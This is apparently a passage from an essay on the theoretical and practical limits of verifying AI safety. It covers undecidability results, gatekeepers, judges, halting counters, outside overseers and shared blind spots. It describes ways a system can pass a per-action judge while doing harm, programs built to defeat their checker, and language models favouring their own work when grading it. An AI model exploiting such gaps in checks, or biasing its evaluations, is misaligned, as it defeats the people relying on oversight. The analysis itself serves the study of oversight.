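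Alfonseca and colleagues used a puzzle called the busy beaver to show how hard such questions are in practice. The puzzle asks which machine with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols before it halts. The best five-state machine then known halted after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but people found new methods for these particular machines, much as Turing expected.

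### What a finite record can settle

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) examines which safety rules a gatekeeper could confirm. He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it runs. The gatekeeper needs evidence for every decision, and a computer must be able to check that evidence in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules: a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request.

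If a program breaks the first rule, the gatekeeper can prove it by running the program until it performs the forbidden operation. But no single system of evidence covers every program that obeys the rule, because "never" concerns infinitely many steps. For the other two rules, neither obedience nor violation can always be proved. Suppose a program publishes ten numbers with one value of the secret and has so far published only nine with another. It may be leaking the secret, or the second run may be slower. Similarly, a program that hasn't answered a request may still answer it.

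Many programs are easy to clear, for instance because their text doesn't contain the forbidden operation. Others are short and readable, but no gatekeeper can currently tell whether they are safe. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is true. They have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no practical test run will show whether the program is safe.

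Pérez-Acle advises writing rules that a program satisfies by visibly doing something. "Publish a signed record before acting" is such a rule, because a finite record can confirm compliance and nothing the program does later can undo it. Many important rules don't fit this form, such as a rule against ever disclosing patients' records, because they concern what a program never does.

He also ran 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions to see how often the first rule causes trouble. Of these, 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test run missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones and a 16-step run missed 2.9 percent, while runs of 128 steps or more missed none in programs of any length. Longer runs didn't solve the problem with secrets. At 1,024 steps the test wrongly rejected 5,433 programs that kept the secret, and at 4,096 steps, 5,434. All of these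 published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds.

These rates apply only to random programs, and an AI system doesn't write programs at random. Pérez-Acle also tested seven quick checkers, each against a program that, like the contrary machine, consults the checker and does the opposite of its answer. Each checker was wrong about that program at all eight time limits he tried. So the small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues accept is little evidence of safety unless we know where the programs come from.

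### Systems built to be checked

Even if no test works for every AI system, engineers can build systems they know how to check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with parts that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a network that reports the probability that a picture shows a cat might return 1.3. A final step that changes anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0 guarantees a valid probability for every picture. Engineers can prove this without understanding the rest of the network.

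A more ambitious version uses a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default. This works for any model that always finishes running, and it takes much less effort than checking every possible input, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 100 by 100 pixels.

The guarantee covers only what the judge measures, so a system can satisfy the judge perfectly while doing the wrong thing. For example, a judge that examines one bank transfer at a time could approve 100 small transfers that together empty an account. Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main difficulty and leave it unsolved.

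The system also has to finish, or there will be no output to judge. A language model does a fixed amount of work for each word, but an agent that keeps feeding its output back into itself may run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that stops the system after a set number of steps, and giving it a goal in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any reward. The counter is safer because it works whatever the system is trying to do. The penalty works only if the system pursues the goal its designers gave it, which is one of the things we wanted to check.

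Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable too. This holds only if the number of possible inputs is also limited, as it is in their network example. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run some other program M for *n* steps, and return "bad" if M has halted by then and "good" if it hasn't. This program finishes for every *n*, but it always returns "good" only if M never halts, and no general test can decide whether M never halts. With a limited number of inputs, trying them all settles the question in principle, but the time required becomes the obstacle. Melo and colleagues suggest designing for something like 2⁸⁰ possible states, which would take two weeks to check at a billion billion states a second.

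Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that checking one finite system isn't enough if the system can rewrite itself, because the guarantee would have to cover every finite system it might become. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. He also uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe program will remain safe after its next rewrite.

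This rules out a single method that could certify every system's future changes in advance. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to check a fixed system at a given moment, so they could also check it again after each change. A designer could require approval for every rewrite and reject any that nobody can show to be safe, as a Gödel machine does. The system would lose some useful rewrites, which he would count as a loss of generality, but many users might accept that.

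According to Pérez-Acle, a cautious gatekeeper of this kind needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden one, though the list may leave out other safe programs. The Linux operating system already uses such a gatekeeper for small programs that extend its core, rejecting any it can't prove safe. But this caution can exclude many safe systems. In a complete survey of very small finite systems, Pérez-Acle found that a simple list admitted 71.9 percent of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

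Alternatively, the gatekeeper can let a program run in isolation and block the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. Any advance check that is always right will sometimes take about as long as running the program, by the diagonal argument with a time limit. Pérez-Acle concludes that an advance check can be faster than isolation in every case only if it sometimes gives a wrong answer or none.

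### Which limits an outside observer escapes

None of these methods depends on who does the checking. A system could in principle filter its own outputs or admit only rewrites it has proved safe. We can see what an outside observer adds by asking which of the limits on self-knowledge no longer apply.

| Limit on a system that examines itself | An observer who escapes it | What that observer still can't do |
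|---|---|---|
| A part has too few settings to represent every state of the whole | one with more memory than the system | represent its own full state as well |
| Recording the state changes it | one separate from the system | measure a whole that includes the observer |
| One test destroys the evidence for another | one with several copies in the same state | identify a machine about which nothing is known in advance |
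| A complete self-simulation finishes too late | a faster one with the starting state | finish a complete simulation of itself in time |
| A system can act against a forecast that it reads | one who keeps the forecast private | announce the forecast and be sure that it comes true |
| A consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency | one who uses a stronger system | prove the stronger system consistent from within |
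| No program judges every program correctly | none | |

The second row also covers the monitors that Fields and colleagues studied. A monitor outside the system can observe the whole system, but nothing observes the monitor.

In the third row, the advantage comes from being able to copy the system, as with the second copy of Moore's two-button box. People who run an AI model can similarly save its state and ask two copies the same question in different wordings. Neither copy has access to the other's answer.

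Most of these advantages come from memory, speed, privacy or the use of copies, which an outside observer doesn't automatically have. A human auditor thinks more slowly than a language model writes and can remember only a tiny part of its state. The auditor needs computers to gain any of the first four advantages. Privacy is easier to get, since the auditor can avoid telling the system what they expect it to do.

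In the last row, neither the system nor an outside checker has an advantage. As with the halting test, no computer can run a perfect test for harm, whether it is inside or outside the system. People might be an exception if no program could reproduce their judgement, but they can't yet tell whether the Goldbach program is safe. So the undecidability of safety is not by itself a reason to prefer outside oversight to self-checking, or the reverse.

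An outsider can still settle some cases that a given checker can't. Suppose a checker never approves an unsafe program. We can adapt Fenner's proof-searching program R to look for the checker's approval of the adapted program's own text and perform the forbidden operation if it finds it. The checker can never approve this program, because approval would make it unsafe, so the program never does anything forbidden. Anyone who knows that the checker is reliable can work this out, but the checker can't certify it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related limit for AI systems that check other programs for harmful behaviour and do nothing harmful themselves.

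But the outsider has a similar weakness. If we replace the outsider's judgement with a reliable program, someone can write a harmless program that it can't approve. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker whose program is *n* bits long always fails to approve some safe program of about *n* bits. Adding more checkers can help approve some of the programs the first one misses, but no finite number of checkers can approve every safe program.

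*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses a measure of information to derive a related limit on safety verification. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that a formal system can't prove that any particular text has a complexity far above the length of the system's own description. The 2026 paper likewise attributes the limit on safety verification to a mismatch between what a formal system can describe and how much information a case contains. More computing power doesn't remove this limit, so an outside verifier needs more or different information to do better.

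### Overseers with the same blind spots

The table assumes that the observer works properly, but even a working observer on another computer may not have an external reference. If two models learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, either can confirm it for the other.

A model may also favour its own work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models asked to grade summaries tended to score their own above those of other writers, even when human readers found them equally good. Training that made a model better at recognising its own text also increased its preference for that text. This suggests that a fresh copy of a model isn't a neutral judge of the model's work, even when it isn't told who wrote what. The risk applies to the automated alignment researchers described earlier, because the monitor that approved their code was the same model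 as they were.

Using another company's model as a checker helps only partly. Two 2025 studies, by Elliot Kim and colleagues and by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that different companies' models often make the same mistakes, and that more capable models tend to share more of them. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Song and colleagues found that more capable models are usually better at checking, so getting a more independent checker may mean accepting a less capable one.

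A checker's independence from the system can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a system makes ten serious mistakes, and a checker catches 90 percent of mistakes when its own errors are unrelated to the system's. It then misses one of the ten on average. But if five of the ten come from a false belief that the checker shares, it misses all five and, on average, half a mistake among the rest, for a total of 5.5. Adding a second checker with the same false belief reduces this only to 5.05. A checker that catches only 70 percent, but whose errors are unrelated to the system's, misses three on average.

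A checker and the AI system it checks may agree often because both are usually right or because they share errors, so their rate of agreement doesn't show how independent the checker is. Testing independence requires comparing their mistakes on questions with known answers. Even then, the result may not hold for new kinds of questions, which could expose shared errors that the test missed.

An overseer with independent information can still do harm by overruling the system too often. Agolli gives a general condition under which a self-assessment can safely overrule a conclusion, and the same reasoning applies to an outside overseer. The system's own information must add nothing, beyond what the overseer has already used, about whether the system's reasoning was sound. Otherwise, the overseer may reject a conclusion worth keeping, depending on how we weigh rejecting sound conclusions against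 accepting unsound ones.

Outside overseers will rarely meet this condition. A system that has read 10,000 pages of a company's accounts may have found something that an auditor with a sample of 50 has missed. The auditor therefore has reason to ask for the relevant pages before rejecting the system's conclusion, but not to let the system act before they are checked. If the system proposes freezing a customer's account, the auditor can delay the action while someone reads the pages, and the delay may do much less harm than a mistake.

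### Overseers who err, lack access or need overseers

Human overseers also make mistakes. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, even though mathematicians check one another's work with unusual care. He also quotes writers who say that people are better than computers at judging the overall argument of a proof and noticing weak ideas, but worse at the repetitive work of checking its formal steps. This is a reason to use both, since each may catch errors the other misses. It also suggests giving them different jobs, because a person who only rereads what a program has already checked line by line will probably add little.

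Overseers may also lack access to a model's internals. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read the whole program with no time limit, and it still can't approve every safe program. A tester who sees only a model's answers has much less information. By Moore's theorem, for any finite set of tests, some different system could have given the same answers. Access to the model's activations helps because researchers can train probes on them. But probes still miss errors that the model represents in the same way as facts.

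Complete separation would make the access problem worse. An observer that the system can't affect at all has a well-protected reference but can't learn anything about the system. Information should flow mainly from the system to the overseer, so that the overseer can read the system's state and records without the system changing the overseer's standards. This protection can't be complete, because the overseer has to evaluate the system's outputs, and those outputs affect its judgement.

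A more serious objection is that the overseer may understand less than the system does. Whether this matters depends on the task. Someone who couldn't have found a proof can still check it with a simple program, but nobody has a similarly simple way to judge whether an economic policy will work over 20 years. In such cases, an overseer can ask the system for predictions that people can test sooner, or approve only the parts of a plan that people understand. Approving only those parts may mean rejecting some good plans, just as Pérez-Acle's lists leave out some safe programs.

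Finally, overseers need oversight too. Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one general AI supervise another doesn't solve the problem, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which raises the same undecidable questions. This is true of a supervisor that has to answer every question about the system, but not of one with a narrow job, such as checking proofs or counting steps. A small program can do that kind of job, and people can examine the whole program. For less well-defined jobs, several overseers can test one another, as the units of a fault-tolerant computer do, but the grounds for believing that enough of them work must still come from outside the group.

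Testing a system can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that the test would harm nobody, and therefore that any simulation would run in isolation. But people have to build that isolation, and they can make mistakes. If someone leaves a test computer connected to a real payment network, a program that attempts a forbidden transfer during the test will move real money. The person in charge therefore has to check the isolation before the test starts, preferably by running a program known to be harmless that tries to reach the outside.
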